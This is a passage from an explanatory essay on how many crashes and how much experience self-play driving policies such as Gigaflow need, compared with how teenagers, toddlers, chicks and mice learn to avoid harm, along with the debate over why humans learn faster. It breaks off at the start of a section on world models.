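CARLA is limited to tens of frames a second because it has to draw every scene (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026, *TerraZero*). Faster simulators skip the drawing and give the policy a list of positions, speeds and road edges. The best documented of these is Gigaflow, from researchers at Apple. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*) used it to train one policy on a trillion transitions, equivalent to 1.6 billion kilometres or 9,500 years of driving. The training took under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs).

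Gigaflow runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. Each world uses one of 128 map variants, which the researchers made by stretching, skewing and flipping eight town maps. Road users start at random places and have to reach random destinations, sometimes through waypoints. Every 0.3 seconds, each road user observes the 20 nearest others, the road edges, the lanes and the traffic lights, but not where the others are going. It then picks one of 12 actions, which change how hard it accelerates, brakes or turns.

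Training uses self-play, in which copies of the same policy control all the cars, lorries, bicycles and pedestrians. It uses no scripted traffic or examples of human driving. Because every road user runs the same policy, the traffic improves as the policy does.

The reward has these main parts:

- Reaching a waypoint or the destination earns 1 point.
- A collision costs $\alpha + 0.1v$ points, where $v$ is the speed in metres per second and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 3.
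- Leaving the road costs between 0 and 3 points, and crossing the line at a red light between 0 and 1.
- Small terms discourage harsh braking, reversing, driving against the traffic and dawdling.

Gigaflow draws new values for most of these weights for each road user in each episode and includes them in the policy's observations, so one network learns many driving styles. Some of its copies are cautious, others jump red lights and a few drive on the wrong side. Up to 5 per cent of road users sometimes can't see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason. The policy has to avoid these faulty drivers but doesn't train on their actions.

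In Gigaflow, the penalty for a crash at 54 kilometres an hour is between 1.5 and 4.5 points, about the reward for reaching a few waypoints. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derived a much larger penalty, at least a million points for a crash probability of one in a million. Their argument assumes that the learner can gain something by taking risks. In Gigaflow a safe route probably takes only a little longer, so a small penalty is enough. A small penalty might not be enough on a real road where pushing into a gap saves minutes.

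### How the policy learns from its drives

Gigaflow trains with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. In addition to the policy, PPO needs a second network, the critic, which estimates the value $V(s)$.

First, all road users drive for 128 steps, or 38 seconds, under the current policy. PPO then works out an "advantage" for every action, which measures how much better or worse things went afterwards than the critic had predicted:

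$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\big[\,r_{t+l} + \gamma V(s_{t+l+1}) - V(s_{t+l})\,\big]$$

Each bracket is the surprise at one step, and the factor $\gamma\lambda$ gives later surprises less weight. Gigaflow uses $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. If a crash is a complete surprise, the action just before it gets the full blame and the action six seconds earlier gets about a third as much. The simpler method in the double-merge example blamed all 250 actions equally.

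Next, PPO changes the policy so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. For each transition it tries to increase

$$\min\Big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,\hat{A}_t\Big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability when the car took it, and "clip" keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose the policy gave a 10 per cent probability to turning towards the edge, and the advantage of doing so was −2. PPO lowers the probability, but once it reaches 8 per cent, this transition has no further effect. The limit stops one batch of crashes from undoing the rest of what the policy has learned.

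PPO trains on the batch three times and then discards it. The advantages are calculated from driving under the old policy and become misleading as the new policy diverges from it, so all the cars have to drive again to collect a new batch.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues added a step they call advantage filtering. Late in training, most transitions show a car driving straight along an ordinary road. The critic predicts their returns almost perfectly, so their advantage is close to zero and training on them barely changes the policy. Gigaflow discards every transition whose advantage is smaller in magnitude than 1 per cent of the largest recent ones. If the largest is around 4, it discards those with advantages between −0.04 and 0.04.

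The filter removed about 80 per cent of all transitions, and over 90 per cent early in training. Training speed rose from 530,000 to 1.2 million transitions a second. In shorter runs with about a third of the computing time, policies trained without the filter also performed worse, failing to reach up to 5 per cent of their destinations in time. Routine data can crowd out rare events, and a related problem made Lipton and colleagues' DQN lose what it had learned from crashes. The filter reduces this crowding, but it can only select from events that have already happened.

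### What the cars could do after one year and after a thousand

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy at several points in training on a motorway where an obstruction forces several lanes to merge into one. They ran the test 100 times at each point, with the same policy controlling every car. The driving times in the table are based on 0.3 seconds per transition, and the computing times are based on 1.2 million transitions per second.

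| Transitions | Driving time | Computing time | Behaviour at the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 year | 1.4 minutes | Cars leave their lanes and crash |
| 1 billion | 9.5 years | 14 minutes | Cars avoid collisions, but only those on the right get through |
| 5 billion | 48 years | 1.2 hours | Some cars merge, but those in the leftmost lane usually fail |
| 10 billion | 95 years | 2.3 hours | Cars sometimes merge from the left lane |
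| 100 billion | 950 years | 23 hours | All cars get through reliably, without incidents |

In a harder test with no traffic lights, road closures forced three streams of traffic to merge into one. The policy managed this reliably only at the end of the run, after a trillion transitions.

In the merge test, the cars learned to avoid collisions after about 83,000 hours of experience, but needed 8.3 million hours, a hundred times as many, before they could all merge reliably. LeCun's "millions of hours" falls within this range, although the cars' task differs from a teenager's in many ways.

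The cars in the first row had probably learned nothing. With the published settings, about 2.6 million road users each drive 128 steps before PPO makes its first update, a round of some 330 million transitions. The test at 100 million transitions came before that update, unless the run began with smaller rounds. The cars were avoiding collisions by the third round. "One year of driving" therefore mainly reflects how many cars Gigaflow runs in parallel, and a design with fewer cars would have started learning after much less experience.

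The early stages also account for a larger share of the driving time than of the distance. The first 95 years of driving cover only 3 million kilometres, an average of less than 4 kilometres an hour, compared with 19 over the whole run.

### Three million kilometres between incidents

At the end of training, the policy drove an average of 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years, between incidents, defined as any collision or departure from the road. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for American drivers, and one crash of any kind per 24,800 kilometres for drivers in San Francisco.

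The test conditions were much easier than those in training:

- Each world held 50 vehicles, and every one drove in the most cautious style.
- The policy chose an action 15 times a second, against about three times a second in training.
- The researchers removed the random disturbances to the cars' movement and the random traffic-light timings.
- They also made each vehicle appear 10 centimetres larger on every side, which built in a safety margin.

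The policy also received exact positions instead of estimating them from camera images. The figure measures how well cautious copies of one policy drive among each other in a simplified town. Human crash statistics include drunk drivers, ice and unpredictable strangers, so the comparison doesn't show that Gigaflow drives more safely than people.

The number is much lower in tests with other traffic. Waymax, a simulator from the robotaxi company Waymo, replays recorded street scenes, with simple rules steering the surrounding cars. The Gigaflow policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 eight-second scenes. The scenes total 98 hours, so it had a collision every 31 minutes on average. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 187 collisions and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. In about 42 per cent of the 187, the vehicle was already touching something when the scene began, usually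 a pedestrian. In most of the rest, a rule-driven car did something such as swerve into it. The same data show the recorded human drivers colliding in 0.61 per cent of scenes, compared with 0.43 per cent for the policy, which suggests that many of the "collisions" are errors in the data.

Even counting only the five avoidable collisions in 98 hours, the rate is about one every 20 hours, far higher than one in 17.5 years. Neither figure is a reliable crash rate for real streets, because the team assigned blame itself and recorded scenes contain more interaction per minute than ordinary driving. The researchers accept that their results don't yet show how well the approach would work in physical cars, which would also face the sim-to-real gap.

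### A trillion transitions for less than $8,000

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues estimate, from public cloud prices, that a million simulated kilometres cost under $5, or less than $8,000 for 1.6 billion kilometres. The stage in which the cars crashed at the merge took less than 90 seconds of computing time and cost under a dollar.

The trillion transitions cover only the final training run. Before it, the team trained many policies to a high standard and watched videos of their crashes to find software errors. Some of the remaining "off-road" incidents turned out to be caused by gaps in the digital map less than a millimetre wide. The team also tuned the training settings in a simplified version of the simulator. Developing the published policy therefore took more than a trillion transitions, but the paper doesn't give the total.

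### Later self-play systems

Gigaflow depends on speed, and other groups have been catching up. Wu and colleagues, at the company Applied Intuition, compared how many steps several simulators complete each second, counting each road user separately. The last column divides a trillion steps by each simulator's speed to show how long it would take to reach that total.

| Simulator | Hardware | Steps per second | Time for a trillion steps |
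|---|---|---|---|
| GPUDrive | 1 server GPU | 22,000 | 17 months |
| Waymax | 1 server GPU | 319,000 | 36 days |
| PufferDrive | 1 server GPU | 745,000 | 16 days |
| TerraZero | 1 server GPU | 1.3 million | 9 days |
| Gigaflow | 8 server GPUs | 530,000 | 22 days |
| TerraZero | 8 server GPUs | 2.8 million | 4 days |

Wu and colleagues took the Waymax and Gigaflow figures from those simulators' developers and measured the rest themselves. Their Gigaflow figure matches its speed without advantage filtering. With filtering, Gigaflow reaches 1.2 million steps a second, which reduces TerraZero's speed advantage from a factor of five to little more than two. A step represents different amounts of driving in different simulators, so the table compares only computing speed.

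TerraZero takes real street layouts from recorded data and adds construction sites, crashed vehicles, parked cars and jaywalkers, none of which Gigaflow models explicitly. Its policies train from scratch without human driving data, and some learned to drive on the left without any example of it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they sacrifice sample efficiency for speed. Simulated steps take so little compute that their method can generate far more than it needs and train on a selection.

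In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), Cornelisse and colleagues also trained with PPO and self-play, using one policy to control up to 64 vehicles per scene. According to *SHRED* (2026), they started each scene from positions in Waymo's recordings and trained only vehicles, whereas Gigaflow generates its own traffic and includes pedestrians and cyclists, although these move according to the same equations as cars. Cornelisse and colleagues' policy never copied human actions, but its training used human data for the starting positions.

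More experience doesn't always produce a better driver. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports on policies trained by self-play for 100 billion steps, with either a simple reward or a more detailed one. The researchers tested them at intervals, both in traffic made up of copies of the policy and among cars that follow a simple rule for keeping their distance. Collision rates differed between the two kinds of traffic, and further training did not close the gap. A policy that trains only among copies of itself learns how those copies behave. The paper credits Gigaflow's random reward weights with overcoming this problem, because they produce different kinds of driver in the training traffic.

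*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's results with PufferDrive, as a step towards driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The policies did not reach Gigaflow's performance. The team made major changes to the training process, so this doesn't show that the original result was wrong, but it suggests that a large number of steps is not enough if the other details of training aren't right.

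All these systems take lists of objects as input. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) calls direct self-play RL from camera images "prohibitively sample-inefficient" for large networks, because every step then takes far more computing.

### Why a trillion is not the minimum

In these experiments, the teams wanted to train a good policy with little money and time, and none tried to find the smallest amount of experience needed. In a fast simulator, the quickest and least expensive approach is often to use more experience than necessary.

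Gigaflow trains a single policy on the pooled experience of about 2.6 million road users. Its 9,500 years of driving come to 32 hours per road user, not much more than a learner driver's 20, although the policy learned from all 9,500 years. Cars that drive at the same time under the same policy make many of the same mistakes, so the thousandth car to misjudge a bend adds little to what the policy can learn from the first 999. Updating the policy after every few hundred cars might require much less driving, but it would leave most of the hardware idle.

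Gigaflow also uses its data only briefly. The filter discards about 80 per cent of transitions before they affect the policy, leaving roughly 1,900 years of driving. PPO discards the rest after three passes. A learner with a replay buffer, such as DQN, can train on the same crash many times.

The timeline shows that 950 years of driving were enough for reliable merging with this method and these settings, but the task may require less. The same run also trained the policy to ride a bicycle, drive a lorry and imitate a reckless driver, which are unnecessary if the goal is only a careful car. With a single car per world and less variety, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues needed less than 20 minutes to train a policy until it stopped improving.

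Gigaflow also makes the task easier than real driving by giving its policy an accurate map and precomputed distances to the destination along every road. A policy that had to work these out from images would have more to learn.

Gigaflow's training run is consistent with Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' lower limit, which is the average number of episodes it takes to meet one crash. The run covered about 530 times the 3 million kilometres between incidents in the final test, well above that limit. Reaching one incident per 3 billion kilometres in the same way would require a longer training run than Cusumano-Towner and colleagues carried out, unless the simulator made dangerous situations more common.

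### The number that researchers leave out

LeCun's claim is about the number of crashes, but neither Dosovitskiy and colleagues nor Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report how many crashes their programs had during training. They report the amount of experience and the crash rate of the finished policy. Crashes in a simulator do no damage, so they had little reason to publish the total.

If the RL driver in CARLA averaged 10 kilometres an hour for 12 days, it covered about 2,800 kilometres. At one collision every 240 metres, its rate after training, it would have had about 11,600 collisions, and it still couldn't drive. This happens to be close to LeCun's 10,000, but the estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. The average speed is a guess, and an untrained driver may crash more often than a trained one. The test also counted a new collision every two seconds while a car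 stayed pressed against a wall, whereas in training the first contact ended the episode.

Gigaflow's first 100 million transitions cover about 12 seconds of driving for each of 2.6 million road users, all controlled by a policy that had probably learned nothing yet. If only one in 260 of them crashed in that time, the run reached 10,000 crashes in its first minute and a half of computing.

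## How people and animals learn to avoid harm

Teenagers also crash while they learn to drive, but few of those crashes happen during lessons. LeCun's comparison covers only the teenager's first 20 hours, which end roughly when the teenager starts driving without an instructor and the crash rate jumps.

### How long people practise

New drivers in Britain report far more than 20 hours of practice. The Department for Transport's *Introducing a minimum learning period for learner drivers (category B driving licence)*, a 2026 consultation paper, cites several studies that asked people who had passed the test how long they had spent learning. The averages ranged from 37 to 52 hours with an instructor and from 13 to 20 hours with family or friends, for a total of between 50 and 72 hours. The figures are from memory, and individual learners probably varied a great deal.

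Britain sets no minimum number of driving hours for learners. The notice *Consultation launched on introducing a Minimum Learning Period* withdrew the average that officials used to publish as a guide, and it now advises learners that the number depends on how quickly they learn. North American laws usually require 40 to 50 hours of supervised driving, while requirements in Australasia range from none to 120 hours.

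Virginia Tech's *New study* (2025) reports that many of the 82 teenagers who drove with four cameras in the car never reached the 45 hours of driving that Virginia requires of learners. Together the teenagers drove nearly 110,000 miles on their learner's permits, or about 1,300 miles each, which would take about 45 hours at an average of 30 miles an hour.

The number of hours also depends on what counts as having learned. Simons-Morton and Ehsani (2016), in *Learning to Drive Safely*, cite research in which most novices learned to steer, brake, turn and keep in lane in about 6 hours. In Britain the typical learner needs 50 hours or more to pass the test. After that, the crash rate falls fastest over the first six months and 1,000 miles of driving alone, and then more slowly for years. Twenty hours is therefore enough to learn to handle a car, but not enough for most British learners to pass.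 The difference hardly affects LeCun's argument, since replacing 20 hours with 72 would cut a ratio in the millions by less than a factor of four. His claim that people learn without crashing is weaker than his claim about hours.

### When the supervisor gets out

Learner drivers have a lot of protection. Lesson cars often have a second set of pedals so the instructor can brake. The instructor also chooses the roads and the time of day, points out hazards and corrects mistakes while they are still small. Licensing rules provide some protection after the test. In Britain, drivers who collect six penalty points in their first two years lose their licence and have to start again. Graduated licensing, which is common in North America and Australia, at first lets new drivers drive alone only in less dangerous conditions.

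Simons-Morton and Ehsani note that supervision can hide what learners still cannot do, because the supervisor's first priority is to keep the car safe. These weaknesses show up later. The National Institutes of Health's *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver’s license* reports that teenagers whose cars were monitored were eight times as likely to have a crash or near miss in their first three months with a licence as in their last three months on a permit. Pnina Gershon, who led the study, said in a press release that there are "some skills that teenagers cannot learn until they are on their own" (quoted in Safety+Health's *Teen drivers’ crash risk spikes after learner’s permit period ends*).

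*Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* gives crash totals per 1,000 newly licensed drivers. The last two columns show these totals as monthly rates.

| Age when licensed | Crashes in first 2 months | Crashes in first 12 months | Per month, months 1–2 | Per month, months 3–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26.0 | 129.7 | 13.0 | 10.4 |
| 17 | 32.5 | 158.3 | 16.3 | 12.6 |
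| 18 | 40.6 | 179.9 | 20.3 | 13.9 |

Every 100 new drivers have between 13 and 18 crashes in their first year, most of them presumably minor. The monthly rates are per driver, not per mile, so if new drivers cover more miles as they gain confidence, their risk per mile falls faster than the table shows. In New Jersey, the AAA Foundation, a road safety charity, found a higher rate of 229 crashes per 10,000 young drivers in the first month after licensing, or about one crash for every 44 drivers.

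The Virginia teenagers who had practised less had a crash or near-crash every 59 hours of driving on average (17 per 1,000 hours), and those who had practised more had one every 83 hours (12 per 1,000 hours). A new driver can therefore expect about one such event in the time a British learner takes to prepare for the test.

Serious crashes are much rarer. According to the Department for Transport, 127 drivers aged 17 to 24 were killed or seriously injured per billion miles in 2024, or one every 7.9 million miles, compared with 24 per billion for drivers aged 56 to 60. The rate for the younger group understates the risk to beginners because the group includes people who have driven for seven years, but LeCun is right that a typical teenager learns without a serious crash. Nationally, the harm is still considerable, with 1,376 young drivers killed or seriously injured that year.

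### What new drivers still have to learn

The AAA Foundation's *Measuring Changes in Teenage Driver Crash Characteristics* (2011) shows which mistakes new drivers stop making. Robert Foss and his colleagues sorted by type and month 256,975 North Carolina crashes that occurred within three years of a teenager's first licence. Crashes while turning left or pulling out of a driveway fell especially fast, as did crashes in which the driver failed to give way or overcorrected. Rear-end crashes fell more slowly. The speed of the early improvement surprised the researchers, because these teenagers had already spent 12 months driving under supervision.

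Crashes in which the driver ran off the road to the right, the mistake in LeCun's cliff example, also fell especially fast. The North Carolina teenagers surely knew that they should stay on the road, but some left it anyway, because knowing that an outcome is bad doesn't tell a driver how fast to take a bend or how far to turn the wheel after a skid. People skip the first stage LeCun described to Fridman, in which the program works out that falling is a bad idea, but they still need practice for the later stages, and some crash while getting it.

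People often learn to avoid harm from near misses that frighten them. For *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?*, Day, Thompson and colleagues (2018) interviewed 13 new British drivers about one, two and three months after they passed the test. None had crashed. They described pulling out and then realising that the gap had been too small, and one had swung onto the wrong side of the road on a bend and been lucky that nothing was coming. The RL programs in the earlier examples, by contrast, got a penalty only for crashing, unless an engineer had added one for near misses to the reward.

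These drivers became less careful in some ways as they gained experience. All of them drove faster as the months went by, followed other cars more closely and accepted smaller gaps. Seven said that changing cars after the test had set them back, because the clutch and steering felt unfamiliar. People too lose some of their skill when the machine changes, though they seem to recover it quickly.

It is not certain that more supervised practice prevents crashes. Virginia Tech reports a 30 per cent difference between teenagers who practised more and those who practised less, but the first group may have been more careful to begin with. The Department for Transport cites an analysis of American states in which a minimum learning period reduced fatal crashes among 16- and 17-year-olds by 7 per cent, while a minimum number of practice hours had no significant effect. *A contemporary examination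 of the effect of driver training*, which describes a planned randomised trial with 999 learners, notes that earlier evidence for mandatory training did not come from rigorous controlled studies.

### Chicks, babies and mice

Psychologists have studied how animals and babies behave at the edge of a real or apparent drop. In *The "Visual Cliff"* (1960), Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk placed a board across the middle of a large sheet of glass. A checked pattern lay directly under the glass on one side and far below it on the other, where the floor seemed to fall away. They put 36 babies aged 6 to 14 months on the board and had each baby's mother call from one side and then the other. All 27 babies who left the board crawled over the shallow side at least once, but only three crawled over the deep side.

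Chicks less than a day old also avoided the deep side, and so did newborn goats and lambs as soon as they could stand. These animals had no chance to learn from falling, so their caution must have been inborn. The babies' behaviour is harder to interpret, because they could already have spent weeks or months crawling and falling. Several babies also backed onto the deep glass by accident while turning towards their mothers, and Gibson and Walk remarked that some would have fallen without the glass. Like the teenagers in North Carolina, these babies could recognise the danger before they could control their movements well enough to avoid it.

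Karen Adolph, a psychologist at New York University, removed the glass and had an experimenter catch the babies. In *Specificity of Learning* (2000), she tested nine-month-olds at a gap in the floor. When they were sitting, a posture they had practised for months, they judged well how far they could lean across the gap. When they were crawling, which was new to them, they fell into gaps that were far too wide. In *Cliff or Step?* (2013), Kari Kretch and Adolph tested one-year-olds at an adjustable drop-off. Those who had crawled for months stopped at a high drop, but those who had just started walking repeatedly stepped over the edge, even when it was 90 centimetres high. Babies seem to learn what their bodies can do, and to relearn much of it for each new way of moving. A general fear of heights from birth should have protected the new walkers too.

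People learn to walk by falling thousands of times. In *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), Adolph and colleagues recorded toddlers aged 12 to 19 months at play and counted an average of 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. A toddler on their feet for six hours a day would fall about 100 times a day, and would reach 10,000 falls, LeCun's number for the car, in a little over three months. These falls do no lasting harm because toddlers are light and have only a short way to fall, and because parents keep them away from the stairs.

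Mice can learn from a single bad experience. In a standard laboratory test, an experimenter puts a mouse in a brightly lit compartment next to a dark one. Mice prefer the dark, so the mouse enters the dark compartment within seconds, where it receives one electric shock to the feet. When the experimenter puts it back in the lit compartment a day later, it typically waits for minutes before entering the dark one or does not enter at all. The program in the mountain road example needed many falls to learn the same kind of lesson.

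The test is easy, though. The shock follows the action at once, so the mouse can easily tell what caused it. The dark compartment looks different from the rest of the apparatus, and the mouse can always stay in the light. Animals also have inborn tendencies to link some events and not others. John Garcia and Robert Koelling (1966) gave rats flavoured water accompanied by flashing lights and clicks. Rats that later felt sick avoided the flavour, while rats that received shocks avoided the lights and clicks. Such rapid learning depends partly on evolution having narrowed down the likely causes.

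Chicks avoid a drop without any falls, mice avoid a shock after receiving one, and toddlers need many falls to learn what their legs can do. Driving draws on innate fear as well as fast and slow learning. A teenager doesn't need to crash to fear a cliff, but no animal evolved to judge a gap in traffic at 100 kilometres an hour. New drivers' crashes from failing to give way suggest that they have to learn this.

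### What players know before a game begins

Researchers can use video games to take away players' prior knowledge and measure the effect. Dubey and colleagues did this in 2018 with a simple platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, and collects a key. A 2026 post on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI researchers, describes the results in detail.

Dubey and colleagues made several versions of the game with the same rules and layout but different graphics. In one, plain coloured blocks replaced the monsters, ladders and keys. In others, background textures hid which surfaces a player could stand on, or things that worked the same way looked different. Another version turned the game on its side, so gravity no longer pulled down the screen. Each change slowed people down. When the researchers hid the main object cues all at once, players took over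 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2. They explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising sequences of moves.

The researchers tested an RL program with a built-in reward for curiosity on a smaller game of the same kind. It did about as well without the familiar objects as with them. It had no prior knowledge that spikes are dangerous, so removing the familiar objects took away nothing it relied on. It was slower when similar things no longer looked alike, because it relied on that regularity too.

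This experiment is the best direct evidence that much of people's speed comes from what they already know. In this game, the effect was roughly a factor of at least ten. That is far less than a factor of a million, but the players could still see, steer and find their way around a screen, and they expected objects to stay where they were. An experimenter can't remove that knowledge from an adult, so the result is a lower limit on how much prior knowledge helps.

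In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis and colleagues (2021) gave a program some of the knowledge that people bring to a new game, namely that the world consists of objects, that objects move and collide according to rules, that some objects act on their own, and that the game has a goal. The program used its first moves in each game to work out the rules, then used those rules to plan ahead. It learned a large set of simple Atari-style games about as quickly as people do.

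Readers of the LessWrong post disagreed about what this proves. One objected that the program wasn't a neural network, so it can't show what deep learning would do with the same knowledge. Another replied that this supports the case for prior knowledge, because a fairly ordinary learning method reached human speed once it had the right assumptions, just as people slowed down when Dubey and colleagues took the assumptions away. Both are right about the games, but the method is hard to apply to driving because somebody had to write the assumptions down. The program was also given a list of the objects on the screen, so it didn't have to find them in an image. An engineer can describe a key and a ladder in a few lines, but has no comparable description of black ice or of a pedestrian about to step off the kerb.

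### Eighty-three million hours and a childhood

The 9,500 years of driving in Gigaflow, the self-play simulator, come to about 83 million hours. That is about 4 million times LeCun's 20 hours, but only about 900 times the roughly 93,500 hours a 16-year-old has been awake, assuming 16 waking hours a day. The table shows the same ratios for two earlier points in the training.

| Human experience | Gigaflow when cars avoided collisions at the merge (83,000 hours) | When all cars merged reliably (8.3 million hours) | Whole run (83 million hours) |
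|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours, LeCun's figure | 4,200 times | 420,000 times | 4.2 million times |
| 72 hours, top of the British range | 1,200 times | 120,000 times | 1.2 million times |
| 93,500 hours awake | 0.9 times | 89 times | 890 times |

The table's estimates range from the machine needing slightly less experience than a person to needing four million times as much. The top row counts experience as if the teenager knew nothing before the first lesson. The bottom row counts every waking hour as driving practice, even those spent reading or eating lunch. Neither is reasonable, and nobody knows how many of the 93,500 waking hours help with learning to drive.

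On the human side, both rows also omit evolution, which supplied the eyes and perhaps some of the caution. They omit the instructor, who can explain in one sentence what a program has to discover, and the century engineers spent adapting roads, signs and cars to human drivers. They also end at the driving test, before a new driver's most dangerous months.

Gigaflow did not have to learn to see, and its total excludes the team's practice runs, just as the teenager's total excludes evolution. But Gigaflow's total does include learning to drive lorries and ride bicycles.

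None of these ratios measures crashes. Toddlers fall thousands of times, and the 93,500 hours include those falls, but people avoid having thousands of failures in a car.

### The dispute over what explains the gap

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, thinks people are simply better learners than AI models. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He attributes this partly to people's very robust value function, a sense of how well things are going before the final result is known. A teenager learning to drive notices at once that a turn was clumsy and can correct it without a teacher, and in Sutskever's account is ready to drive after 10 hours.

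RL programs can also have value functions, such as Gigaflow's critic. But the critic starts untrained and learns its forecasts from crashes and arrivals, whereas a teenager already feels uneasy about going too fast in the first driving lesson. Sutskever suggests that evolution built part of this sense into human emotions. He mentions a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. Sutskever also says that a value function speeds up learning but doesn't make anything possible that was impossible without it, and he regards poor generalisation as the deeper problem.

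Sutskever accepts that evolution may account for much of our skill in seeing and moving, because our ancestors needed both for millions of years. His case for a better learning method therefore rests on skills too recent for evolution to have shaped, such as mathematics and programming. Cars are also recent, but driving depends heavily on vision and a sense of motion, so learning to drive quickly is weaker evidence for a better method than learning algebra quickly. Sutskever has ideas about the missing principle but declined to describe them, so others can't test them.

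Patel goes further in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), arguing that Waymo and Tesla have needed a thousand to ten thousand times as much data as a teenager, even if the teenager's 16 years of physical experience count as training. Mileage figures in the LessWrong post allow a rough check. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver. At 25 miles an hour, that takes 8 million hours, or 86 times a 16-year-old's waking life. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance software, which at the same speed is about 4,300 times that waking life. Patel's range fits Tesla's fleet but not Waymo's road miles, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Neither total measures how much data the companies used for training.

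Patel rejects the idea that evolution did the equivalent of this training. He puts the human genome at 3 gigabytes, of which only 1 or 2 per cent codes for proteins, while the largest AI models take up terabytes. (Three billion base pairs at two bits each come to 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his point.) He thinks evolution could have supplied settings and goals for learning, but not the learned content. This is a good argument against an inborn driving policy, but a weaker one against inborn caution, because an instruction to avoid sudden drops takes up very little space. Gibson and Walk's chicks had this caution on their first day. In the cliff example, such a short instruction would prevent most of the program's falls.

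Sensory experience is another possible explanation. LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 1.15 million gigabytes through the eyes, 57 times the text used to train a large language model. According to the LessWrong post, this is much too high, because each nerve fibre in the eye carries closer to 10 bits a second than 10 bytes. With this and other corrections, the post's estimate is that a 12-year-old has received about 15 times as much visual information as a large text collection of 2026 contains.

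Patel replies that people who are blind or deaf from birth miss much of this information and are just as intelligent. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, makes the same objection and adds that most of what people see is repetitive, like a day in front of a screen. This is a good argument against the claim that general intelligence comes from sensory data, but it doesn't settle much about driving, which nobody can do without sight. A teenager who had been blind until the first lesson would presumably need far more than 20 hours to learn.

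According to the LessWrong post, most of the gap comes from prior knowledge and, for self-driving cars in particular, the size of the model. In this view, a teenager is "fine-tuned on driving" after almost two decades of general training. The post also gives a reason to doubt LeCun's remedy. Waymo and Tesla already train their software inside learned world models, so the lack of one can't be why they need so much data. But they can't fit a very large network into a car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at most, while the brain has around 150 trillion synapses. If one synapse corresponds to one parameter, which is very uncertain, the brain is over 4,000 times larger.

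Size matters because larger networks learn more from each example. For language models, researchers have found that the prediction error $L$ roughly follows

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the amount of training data, and $E$ the error that no model can avoid. $A$ and $B$ are constants, and both exponents are close to 0.3. Patel uses this formula to argue that size can't explain the gap. When developers divide a fixed computing budget in the best way between size and data, the last two terms come out about equal. An infinitely large network would remove the size term, so the data term could double without making the total error worse. Doubling it means dividing $D$ by $2^{1/0.3}$, or about 10. People, he says, are thousands to millions of times more efficient than that.

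The calculation is right for a model with that balance, but a network that has to fit into a car doesn't have it. Its size is fixed while its developers keep adding data, so the size term can be much larger than the data term. If it were nine times as large, an infinitely large network would let the data term grow tenfold, and $D$ could shrink by a factor of $10^{1/0.3}$, which is more than 2,000. Patel's limit of 10 therefore does not refute the post's argument about cars. The formula does not prove that argument either, because it describes text prediction and nobody in this dispute shows that driving follows it with the same exponents.

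Gwern points to studies that compare networks with people or animals from similar starting points. When researchers raised chicks in virtual reality and compared their vision with a network's, or trained networks on about as much language as a child hears, the networks learned roughly as well from small amounts of data. He considers it an unsolved puzzle that networks do so well in these narrow tests but still need so much data overall.

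Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, replied in the comments on the LessWrong post. He agrees that comparing 30 hours of lessons with Waymo's data is unfair. As a fairer comparison, he proposes giving a general learning program 18 years of varied experience in virtual worlds, video games, online videos and books, and then 30 hours in a real car with a little instruction. He argues that no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one existed, he says, somebody would have used it, since that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

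This argument rests on what companies have not built, so its strength depends on whether it was practical for them to try. The post's author replies that such a network might be too large for a car's computer and that training it would take a great deal of computing, but concedes that some algorithmic ideas are missing, especially for world models that keep learning in new surroundings. Byrnes had already rejected both practical objections, without giving his reasons there.

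The disagreement is therefore now about what a large network with broad experience could do with existing methods. The post's author sees a 60 per cent chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, a program that learns Atari games from about two hours of play, could learn to drive as well as a person. It would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current computer and about two years of varied real driving. Two years of non-stop driving is 17,500 hours, about 240 times what a learner needs by even the slower British averages. The author doesn't estimate how many crashes would happen along the way.

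## Experiments that reduce the experience needed

EfficientZero V2, the program in the LessWrong author's forecast, learns quickly partly because it learns to predict the game it is playing. Researchers have tried the same idea on simulated cars. Others have added recordings of human drivers, or trained one network to drive before training a second one to see. Each method saves something, but often computing time or human recordings rather than driving experience.

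### Practising inside a learned predictor

A program that learns with a world model usually repeats five steps:

1. The car drives for a while under its current policy, and the program stores the transitions.
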